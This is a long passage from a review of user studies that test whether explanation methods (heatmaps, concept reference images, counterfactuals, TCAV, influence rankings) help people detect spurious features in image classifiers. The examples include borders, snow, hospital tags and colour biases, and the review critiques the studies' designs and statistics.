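LRP is the most informative baseline, even though Grad-CAM scored higher. CRP runs the same backward calculation as LRP for one channel at a time, so the concept-conditional heatmaps for all the channels in a layer add up to the LRP heatmap. People scored 24 points higher with CRP than with LRP. Since both methods calculate relevance the same way, the difference must come from how the CRP display divided up the result, what it added, or both.

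Dividing the heatmap by channel could have helped a lot by itself. In a single heatmap, participants have to notice the relevance on the border alongside the relevance on the animal or object in the middle. If one channel responds mostly to the border, its heatmap will show little besides a frame. A participant could then answer yes without looking at a reference image.

The text labels, which none of the heatmap groups received, are a more serious problem. MILAN, a program that describes sets of images in words, drafted a label for each channel, and the researchers refined the drafts where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a border or a black edge, the participant could answer by reading it. The researchers knew about the border when they edited the labels, so they could have made the wording more helpful without meaning to.

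The masked copies of the input picture may also have helped. They show the pixels in the relevant area, which can be easier to interpret than a coloured heatmap.

So the reference images were one of several advantages the CRP group had, and the data don't show how much of the 24 points came from them. It could be most of them, since a row of pictures reduced to their black edges would make the channel's concept hard to miss. It could also be close to zero, if the labels and the separate heatmaps were already enough to answer the question. Achtibat and colleagues mostly claim that the CRP and RelMax approach as a whole beats the four heatmap methods on this task. Their results support that, but a claim about reference images alone would need different evidence.

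The uncounted dropouts could matter here too. The CRP display was the most demanding of the five, and if careless workers abandoned it more often than a simple heatmap, the 25 people who finished it would have been more careful than the other four groups.

### A border that everyone knew about

Every participant knew that the border was the suspected spurious feature, so they only had to infer whether the model used it. They could do this by searching the display for anything like a border and answering yes if they found it. The reference images could be excellent for this purpose and still fail to alert someone who had never thought about borders. Later experiments test that harder task by not telling participants about the artefacts.

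Achtibat and colleagues themselves say that participants' prior knowledge of the artefact and differences in their technical and subject training may have affected the outcome. They recommend that future work study these two factors separately to find out whether such explanations help people assess a model's unexplored behaviour. They also point out that Mechanical Turk workers may spend hours on unrelated studies, which can hurt their performance. Tiredness would presumably affect all five groups, but it might well have the largest effect on the group with the most to read.

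The study also used only one artefact, a black border, whose location in a heatmap already reveals what it is. The experiment therefore doesn't test features such as a red patch on a bird's head, for which reference images should have the greatest advantage, and it may understate their value. But a border is also unusually easy to recognise in a reference image because it is black, straight-edged and always in the same place, while fur texture or a slight blur would be much harder to spot. The result therefore doesn't show whether people would do better or worse with another artefact.

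The experiment also tested only one network that uses the border and one that doesn't, so having 25 people in each group doesn't show how much the results would vary between networks. Another pair, trained from a different starting point, might divide the border among its channels differently and give a better or worse display.

### How the researchers chose the sample size

According to the paper, the researchers chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy between their method and the others would become significant. This could describe a calculation made before the study, which would be fine, or it could mean that they kept recruiting until the test came out significant. Recruiting that way biases the result, because chance differences come and go as data arrive and the researcher stops at a favourable moment. If two methods are equally good, and someone tests the difference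 after every five participants per group, up to 25, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they will wrongly report a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Even if data collection stopped at a favourable moment, the main finding probably holds. The p-values for CRP against each of the other methods were all below 0.0008, whereas stopping at the first significant result usually gives a p-value much closer to 0.05. The differences would also remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The size of the advantage remains uncertain. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 27 points for CRP's lead over Grad-CAM, and stopping at a favourable moment would tend to make the central estimate of 17 too high.

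### The comparison that would isolate the images

The obvious next experiment would show all participants the same four channels with the same concept-conditional heatmaps, and give half of them reference images as well. Text labels should be left out entirely, or given to a random half of each group so that their effect can be measured separately. A third group could see reference images from unrelated channels, much as Colin and colleagues replaced the informative panel in the older recognition test. If this group did as well as the group with the correct images, the content of the correct images would not explain any improvement over heatmaps alone.

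This study would not be expensive. Individual scores in the CRP group had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the images account for half of CRP's 24-point lead over LRP, around 32 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting their effect. If they account for a quarter of it, the study would need about 126 people per group.

No later study appears to have run this comparison on the border task. The nearest design is the survey by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, which varied the heatmaps but not the photographs, and did not test whether people could detect an artefact. Its way of assigning the two versions would suit a repeat of the border study. Each person would judge some pictures with reference images and others without, but never the same picture both ways. Differences in skill or care between the groups would then matter much less, because each person could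 serve as their own comparison.

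## Wolves on snow and synthetic animals: two tests with a known bias

Participants in the border experiment knew which feature was under suspicion. Two other teams also tested people on classifiers with a known bias, but left them to find it. In one test, the classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow or grass around them, so the bias is separate from the animal. Heatmaps helped people with the snow, as one would expect. In the other test, the classifier relies partly on an animal's colour and the shape of its body parts, so the bias overlaps the object. People who saw reference images did worse than chance with the colour, although one would expect reference images to have their greatest advantage there.

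### Predicting the model's next answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure whether an explanation teaches people anything about a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced the husky-and-wolf task in 2016, had asked people whether they trusted the classifier. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's output, reasoning that someone who has understood a model's rule can apply it to a new picture.

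In each of three rounds, a participant studies five photographs, each with the model's answer and an explanation, and then predicts the model's answers for seven new photographs shown without explanations. Hiding the explanations matters because a participant could get the answer from a heatmap without learning the rule. The model is wrong about half of the husky and wolf photographs, so someone who just names the animal scores 50%.

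One group saw no explanations. Another saw a control heatmap, which marked the eye-catching parts of each picture independently of the model. Six more groups each saw one kind of heatmap computed from the model. The study tested only heatmaps. The researchers point out that its procedure would also suit concept explanations, but the concept results on this task come from a later paper.

The utility score compares people who saw explanations with people who did not:

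$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ images with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ images without})}$$

The overall score combines the three rounds. On the husky task, people without explanations averaged 61.6% and people with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5%, so Grad-CAM's score is 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

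Besides the husky task, the study included two scenarios without a planted bias. In one, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. In the other, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. About 240 participants per scenario, or 30 per group, remained after screening for attention and understanding. An asterisk marks scores significantly better than those with no explanation.

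| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Saliency marks the pixels where a tiny change would alter the class score most. Gradient × Input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity over noisy copies of the image.

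The maximum utility differs between the columns. People without explanations already averaged 75% on the leaves, so perfect accuracy there would give a utility of 1.33, compared with 1.62 for the huskies. A utility of 1.13 is therefore a larger share of the possible improvement on the leaves than it would be on the huskies.

Grad-CAM's coarse maps worked well for snow, which fills large areas of a photograph. They had helped much less with the border, which was narrower than a single cell of the map. The finely detailed Saliency maps did better for the leaves, where the classifier seems to use veins or edges. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit coarse and fine features. An auditor who doesn't yet know what the bias looks like can't choose a method on that basis, although SmoothGrad helped in both scenarios.

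No heatmap helped with the foxes. The researchers think this is because heatmaps show where a model looks but not what it responds to there, and knowing that a model looks at the ears is little help when both classes of fox have ears. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when the patches were more alike, and the fox patches were very alike. But Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any value for the foxes, and still helped people significantly. The explanation may be right, but similarity alone is not enough to predict whether a heatmap will help.

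A participant who thinks snow is a sensible way to recognise a wolf can still predict the model's outputs perfectly, so a high score on this task doesn't mean that people detected a fault.

### Crops for each concept

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same test to concept explanations. Its method finds a class's concepts automatically and shows each as a set of image crops.

It starts with the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. This is a good choice for finding faults, since a husky on snow that the model calls a wolf will be among the wolf images. CRAFT cuts the images into crops and records how strongly each crop activates the units of one layer. The result is a table of numbers $A$ with a row for each crop and a column for each unit, which CRAFT approximates as a product of two smaller tables:

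$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a pattern of activation across the units. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, if a layer has three units, "snow" has the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "fur" has the pattern (0, 3, 1), then a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two parts snow and one part fur. Because no number can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The crops with the largest amounts of a concept become its reference set.

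To find out which concepts the model uses, CRAFT multiplies the amounts of all concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1, recomputes the class score $Y$, and repeats this many times. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the score's variation that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. It is zero for a concept that has no effect on the score.

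In one example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts are dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow. An ordinary heatmap of the photograph does not reveal the ski trousers concept.

The researchers checked whether the crops in a set belong together by asking people to find which of five crops came from a different concept. The 36 machine-learning professionals succeeded 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting a concept into narrower ones using an earlier layer raised these figures to 75% and 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was significant.

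In the prediction test, one group saw the crops with heatmaps marking where each concept occurred in the photograph, and a second group saw only the crops. A third saw concepts from ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and clusters them. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, next to the accuracy for the best heatmap from the 2021 study in each scenario.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
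|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best heatmap | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, crops only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

On the husky task, people predicted the model's output correctly 94% of the time, a utility of 1.53, after seeing a handful of photographs. Nobody had told them about the snow. This is probably the best evidence that people can find a bias without a hint, although the task pushed them to look for a rule, and the rule was simple.

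It is less clear how much the reference images contributed to this success. People who saw only the crops scored about two points higher than those who saw Grad-CAM, but the crops-only group had just 22 members, each making 21 predictions, so chance could easily produce such a gap. Adding concept heatmaps to the crops raised scores by another ten points. So when a bias occupies its own region of the image, reference crops seem to work about as well as a good heatmap, and the two together work better than either alone.

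Even this comparison needs some caution. Fel and colleagues recruited people only for the three concept groups and took the heatmap scores from the 2021 study, so they did not assign people at random to crops or heatmaps. They also accepted workers with somewhat less experience on Mechanical Turk. For the husky task, they report group sizes of 32, 22 and 22, which add up to 76, but the paper gives a total of 84.

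With the foxes, all three concept groups did worse than people without explanations. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to define and may encourage confirmation bias. The crops may have given people plausible theories about ears or fur that did not match what the model was doing.

### Biases on the animal itself

Photographs of real animals are awkward for experiments on overlapping biases, because people already have ideas about wolves and researchers can't change only the colour of a wolf's coat. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) avoids both problems with a program that renders two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and two at either end for limbs. In Peeky one pair of limbs slides inwards along the spine, and in Stretchy it slides outwards. Researchers can set the animal's colour, the shape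 of its blocks, its rotation and the background independently, and can make any of them predict the class.

In a pilot, 30 people with academic degrees looked at 150 of these pictures, with no other explanation of the model. The pictures were arranged in five columns, from those the model confidently called Stretchy to those it confidently called Peeky. 83% of participants recognised that the model used limb position, the intended feature, but only 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. They weren't just agreeing with every suggestion, since 83% correctly said that the model didn't use the background. Schuessler and colleagues were pleased, because about half of people missed each bias and a better explanation could help more of them find it.

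In the main study a year later, *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) biased the colour and shape of the blocks and left rotation random. Some animals had limbs in a middle position that fitted both classes equally well. Among these, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, so the network could gain accuracy by using colour. Among animals whose limbs clearly showed their class, Stretchies mostly had round blocks and Peekies mostly had cubes, but shape gave no extra information about the ambiguous ones.

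The researchers then checked what the network had learned by changing one property at a time. Changing limb position altered the predicted class 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. Limb position, colour and block shape also moved the score in a consistent direction, so they counted as relevant. Background and posture (rotation and bending) did not, so they counted as irrelevant. However, participants who called posture relevant had some justification, because bending the animal typically moved the score slightly more than changing its block shape did, though in no consistent direction.

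The study had 240 participants, all recruited through the Prolific website. They watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and saw one of three displays, each with 50 images. The first was a smaller version of the pilot's grid, with example images sorted by the model's score. The second showed automatically discovered concepts, with five reference images in each row and the relevant regions highlighted. The third showed counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to change the model's output. Participants then received a list of five properties and marked each as relevant or irrelevant to the model.

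| Property | Relevant? | Example images | Discovered concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb position | yes | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100.0% |
| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

These are percentages of correct answers from the 192 people who remained after Sixt and colleagues removed those whose written comments were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. They removed 9 of the 80 people who saw example images, 18 who saw counterfactuals and 21 who saw concepts. If the display itself confused some of the people they removed, the scores for counterfactuals and concepts are slightly too high.

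Small differences in the table mean little. In a preliminary study, 74% of the 43 people who saw the same kind of example grid were right about block shape, compared with 93% in the main study.

### Why the discovered concepts did worse than plain examples

Participants' comments explain much of the failure. The animal's colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same few pixels, so a highlight on the animal could refer to any of them, as one participant pointed out. Another expected only the limbs to be highlighted if limb position mattered, but saw the whole animal highlighted every time. Limb position is a relation between the limbs and the spine, which is hard to show by highlighting a region.

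The concepts were also poor summaries of the model. Sixt and colleagues extracted ten by matrix factorisation and kept the five that correlated best with the model's score, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Even the strongest concept accounted for about 12% of the variation in the score. Because the link was so weak, the researchers did not label any concept as typical of Peeky or Stretchy, in case the labels confused people. Without labels, participants had no direct way to tell how a concept affected the answer. The example grid looks much cruder, but it sorts every picture by the model's output, so someone who notices that the red animals are mostly on one side has learned something about the model.

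People in all three groups also made the mistake of expecting a relevant property to hold without exception. Many dismissed colour because they could see blue animals of both kinds, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. This matters for reference images generally because spurious features are usually tendencies, so a viewer who demands a perfect pattern will reject many of them.

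None of this fully explains a score of 32%. People who were only confused would have been right about half the time, but this group scored below 50% on every property. They called the relevant properties relevant 37% of the time and the irrelevant ones relevant 75% of the time, and four in five thought the background mattered. These answers are hard to reconcile with the comment about highlights on the animal. The display may have systematically misled people, or someone may have scored this group's answers the wrong way round, though nothing in the paper suggests such an error. If there was one, the true score would be 68%, which is 13 points below the score for the example images, so the concepts would still come last.

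### Similar concepts, opposite results

CRAFT and the Two4Two study get their concepts from closely related methods. Both methods factorise a table of activations and can show reference images with highlighted regions. People who saw these concepts correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 94% of the time, but did worse than chance with the synthetic animals.

The location of the bias very likely explains part of this difference, since a crop of snow shows little besides snow, while a picture of a red, round-blocked, tilted animal shows several possible biases at once. But too many other things differed for it to be the whole explanation. CRAFT ranked its concepts by their effect on the class score, and its participants saw the model's answer next to each photograph they studied. They also saw small crops, whereas the Two4Two group saw whole pictures. Finally, CRAFT's participants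 predicted labels, while the Two4Two group judged a list of properties, and a person can get a feeling for which pictures count as wolves without being able to say why.

In the synthetic animal test, no group saw heatmaps on their own, even though Sixt and colleagues designed the overlapping biases to be difficult for heatmaps. Participants might have done as badly with heatmaps as with the concepts, or better because they would have had less to misread.

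The leaf and fox tasks come closest to filling this gap, because the useful features lie on the object and people tried both kinds of explanation. People shown only crops did no better on the leaves than people shown the best heatmap, and neither explanation helped with the foxes. But these classifiers had no planted bias, and the heatmap and concept groups came from separate studies, so neither team compared reference images with heatmaps for the same overlapping bias.

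### Changing the image instead

Viewers of a counterfactual image don't have to search for a common theme, because most of the picture stays the same. If a network recognises a bird species by its red patch, the counterfactual should show the same bird on the same branch, with the red fading as the class score falls.

Sixt and colleagues produced theirs with an invertible network, which can turn its internal description of an image back into pixels. The network $\varphi$ converts a picture $x$ into a list of features $z$, and the class score is $w^{\mathsf T} z + b$. Adding a multiple of the weights $w$ to the features raises the score by a known amount, and running the network backwards gives the altered picture:

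$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta y = \alpha\, w^{\mathsf T} w$$

With two features and weights of 1 and 2, $w^{\mathsf T} w$ is 5, so a step of $\alpha = 0.4$ raises the score by 2. Each row of the display showed one animal at several such steps, from clearly Peeky to clearly Stretchy.

People who saw these rows found the colour bias 82% of the time, compared with 59% for the example images, and all of them recognised that limb position mattered. Yet their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (p = 0.44), mainly because they did worse on the background. Their average hit rate across the properties was 91%, compared with 79% for the example images, and their average false-alarm rate was 25%, compared with 17%. The researchers had planned only the overall comparison, so the differences on single properties are less certain, although they remained significant after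 a correction for multiple tests.

The false alarms occurred because the altered pictures also changed slightly in background colour, although the background had no consistent effect on the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background shifted by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for limb position. Of the participants who wrote about the background, 29 saw no change and 21 noticed one. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background mattered.

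So counterfactuals are informative only to the extent that their changes are selective. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists the requirements, some of which conflict. The change must be large enough to see, because faint noise that means nothing to a person can often flip a network's answer. Ideally, each counterfactual alters a single concept, and several together cover everything the model uses. In the Two4Two display, limb position, colour and block shape all changed at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a newer method that tries to keep such changes separate. The paper argues for counterfactuals over heatmaps partly because, in earlier user studies, heatmaps were no better than the nearest training examples at helping people judge a model's decisions.

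Counterfactuals also make it easier to ask people whether the model should be using a feature. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an original picture next to its altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data or discard it. If the bird is plainly the same species without its red patch, adding the altered picture with the original label teaches the classifier to stop relying on red. Most of the paper's experiments replaced the person with a second network, so they provide more evidence about whether such corrections work than about whether people make them reliably.

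## Dog breeds with an undisclosed artefact

People who learned to predict the husky classifier noticed without a hint that it relied on snow, but the task prompted them to look for a rule. An engineer approving a finished model has no such prompting. To test how much a warning matters, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers and told only one of two groups that the models might rely on spurious signals. They concluded that people rejected a faulty model only when they had both the warning and one kind of concept explanation. The ratings are harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests, and none of the explanations was quite a reference set.

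### Making sure that a model is faulty

Before involving any people, the researchers built models with known faults by adding an artefact to the training pictures of a single class and training a network on the result. The artefact was a hospital's "MGH" tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The pictures came from collections of children's hand X-rays (which the network sorts into five stages of growth), X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

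A network trained on tagged pictures might still ignore the tag, so the researchers checked. They took pictures without the artefact that the model did not assign to the affected class, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x + c) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $c$ the artefact, $\hat y$ the model's label and $j$ the class that carried the artefact in training. If pasting the tag onto 100 hand X-rays changes the model's label to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted models scoring above 0.85 as relying on the artefact, and models scoring below 0.1 for every artefact and every class as clean. As in the border experiment, this leaves out the cases in between. They trained five models of each kind from different starting points, so their measurements of the explanations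 do not depend on a single pair of models.

### Heatmaps of tagged and untagged pictures

The researchers compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. They made three main comparisons:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's heatmap of a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
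- The false-alarm measure compares the clean model's heatmap of a tagged picture with the same ideal. A high value is bad, because the clean model does not use the tag. (A second version compares the clean model's heatmap with the faulty model's.)
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' heatmaps of pictures without the tag. A high value means that an auditor who has only such pictures would see nothing unusual.

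These are the results for the dog breeds:

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

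The two rows are almost the same, so heatmaps of tagged dogs look much alike whether or not the model uses the tag. The second row is needed because the first alone would suggest that heatmaps reveal the tag. With the plain gradient method, the clean model's heatmaps are even slightly closer to the ideal. Results were better on the hand X-rays, where the known-signal values were 0.09 to 0.21 above the false-alarm values. All four methods failed on the blur, even when the researchers knew where to look.

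Guided Backprop has the highest score in every row, good or bad. It passes only positive signals back through the network, and earlier work found that heatmaps made this way hardly depend on the network's later layers. That would explain why its heatmaps for different models look alike.

A more recent experiment suggests why a clean model's heatmap might mark a tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. For others, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help predict the animal. The first group learned to use the watermark, since their performance dropped sharply on pictures where it no longer predicted the animal. But in both groups, all five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an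 average pixel. Across the two groups, the presence of a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this relative importance, while the watermark's usefulness during training explained only 2% or 3%. The heatmaps mostly marked what stands out in the picture. However, the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against a class, and keeping that distinction might have separated the two groups better.

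The cause-for-concern values are more ambiguous. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps do not alert an auditor to an unknown tag, but values around 0.4 are weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps of untagged pictures do differ. If the heatmaps of two clean models also have a similarity of about 0.4, this difference is the usual variation between networks and would not help an auditor.

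An auditor will also usually have tagged pictures to look at. If one of five equally common classes carries the tag, a random sample of 20 pictures will include at least one tagged picture about 99% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{20}$). The auditor then has to recognise that the tag might be a problem, and comparing heatmaps can't measure whether they do. The measure fits best where the artefact is rare, or where somebody has removed it from the test pictures but not the training pictures.

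### Concept scores for concepts that someone has to name

The second kind of explanation was TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user chooses a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a probe to find its direction $v_C$, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did for "horse". TCAV then calculates how the score for class $k$ changes when the activations $a$ move a little way in that direction:

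$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v_C$$

The function $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a class score. Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so making the picture more tag-like would raise the class score. The user sees a chart with one bar for each concept.

The hand concepts were the wrist, two forearm bones and three sets of finger joints, the parts a radiologist inspects. The dog concepts included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. The researchers used 325 pictures for each concept and trained each probe 100 times to screen out directions that arose by chance.

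When they tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, the scores separated the faulty model from the clean one. They could not detect reliance on the blur, even by testing for it. TCAV was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. But when they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the two models' scores. An engineer who never thinks of the tag would see a sensible chart about wrists and finger joints. (The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a difference too small for the test is unlikely to catch an engineer's eye.)

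ACE doesn't require anyone to name concepts, and a group of its picture segments that all show a tag could serve as a reference set. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation on their artefacts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur. That may still be enough to form a group of tags, since a reference set needs only a few good examples, but the researchers did not show ACE's output to participants.

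### Training pictures ranked by influence

The third kind of explanation shows real training pictures, which makes it the closest of the three to a reference set. It ranks them by an estimate of how much the model's error on a given test picture would change if that training picture counted for more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on a picture, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $H$ describes how the training error curves as the weights change. Ignoring $H$, a training picture ranks high if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that affects the model's error on the test picture. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

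When the test picture had a tag, a model that relied on the tag ranked more tagged pictures at the top. The same was true of the stripes and even the blur. But these models also scored better on a standard check of such rankings, which measures the share of top pictures that belong to the test picture's own class. The theory is that a sound model should learn about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. If every pre-puberty hand in the training data has a tag, a model that matches tags will score very well. The researchers warn that the check can give false confidence in a faulty model.

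An influence ranking can contain the same photographs as a reference set, but it is made for one prediction rather than one unit. It combines everything that affected the prediction, so its top pictures may share a tag, a pose and a shade of grey, with no way to separate these features. A reference set also doesn't require a tagged test picture. If an auditor ranks units by their average contribution to a class, as Singla and Feizi did, a unit that responds to tags could appear near the top, and the auditor would then see its tagged pictures. An auditor using influence rankings has to choose a tagged picture first, which Adebayo and colleagues regard as the critical step.

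### Two hundred people rate the models

Participants saw the dog-breed models with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, ranked training pictures or, as a control, only the models' predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The paper presents its conclusions as being about practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Another 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field.

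The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, apparently from a comparison with the control group.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Ranked training pictures | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

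Only the TCAV group's median for the faulty model fell below the middle of the scale, and only with a warning. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that none of the methods works for an undisclosed artefact, and that only TCAV works for a disclosed one.

The first conclusion is a little too strong. People who were given heatmaps or TCAV scores but no warning rated the faulty model 3 and the clean one 4, while the control group rated both 4. They seem to have liked the faulty model less, though they did not reject it, and a careful company might investigate a model rated 3.

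TCAV's success with a disclosed artefact also looks weaker when the clean and faulty models are compared. The gap between their ratings was one point with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which took the faulty model from 3 to 2. In signal detection terms, people may have become stricter without becoming better at telling the models apart. The comparison with the control group is more favourable to TCAV, because warned people without explanations gave the faulty model a 4, two points higher than the TCAV group did.

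Both arguments are weak, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse. The warned control group preferred the faulty model to the clean one by one point, even though they had no explanation that could have misled them, so a one-point gap may mean nothing. The full distributions of ratings would allow a better comparison of sensitivity.

The ranked training pictures are the closest thing here to reference images, and they did worst. People who saw them gave every model a 3, whether or not they had been warned. Among people who hadn't been warned, this was lower than the control group's rating for the clean model as well, so the pictures seem to have made people more doubtful in general. Perhaps people can learn little about a model from a row of dogs of the right breed.

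The researchers do not report participants' reasons in detail. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, describes a related study of heatmaps for dog breeds in which participants chose their reasons from a list. Two of the reasons were about whether the predicted breeds were correct, and two were about whether the heatmap highlighted the parts participants expected. Someone who judges a model by its predicted breeds will approve of a faulty model as long as those are correct, which may be why the control group rated the faulty model so well.

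The paper doesn't make clear whether the chart shown to the unwarned TCAV group included a bar labelled with the artefact. Such a bar would have given them a hint of the problem. Without it, they had only ears, heads and colours to judge by, and it is unclear why they would have marked the faulty model down.

### Evidence that only a machine can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain plenty of information about unknown artefacts. They replaced the human judge with a second neural network, which predicts from one explanation whether the model being explained is faulty. The score is the share of correct predictions, and chance is 50%.

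They trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each artefact, using simple pictures of geometric shapes. The judge learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each. The theory behind the score is that, for the best possible judge, the average error in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two collections of explanations are. If faulty and clean models produce the same explanations, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 and the judge can only toss a coin. If the explanations never overlap, it is 1 and the judge makes no errors. Real judges fall short of the best possible one, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

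| Pictures | Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Flat shapes | Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Flat shapes | Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3D shapes | Square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3D shapes | Stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3D shapes | Noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps, and the influential examples were again ranked training pictures. Concept extraction came last in every row but one. It reduces each picture to predictions about a few predefined concepts, so the judge had less information. This result is only weak evidence about reference images, which contain far more than a short list of concept labels.

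Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier measures are hard to interpret. Their artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1 for perfect heatmaps. The noise scored 51% on their own measure. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the known-signal measure probably depends heavily on how the heatmaps are prepared.

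On the 3D shapes, the judge identified faulty models at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of pictures that lacked the artefact and came from classes that had never carried it, though Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault in these heatmaps.

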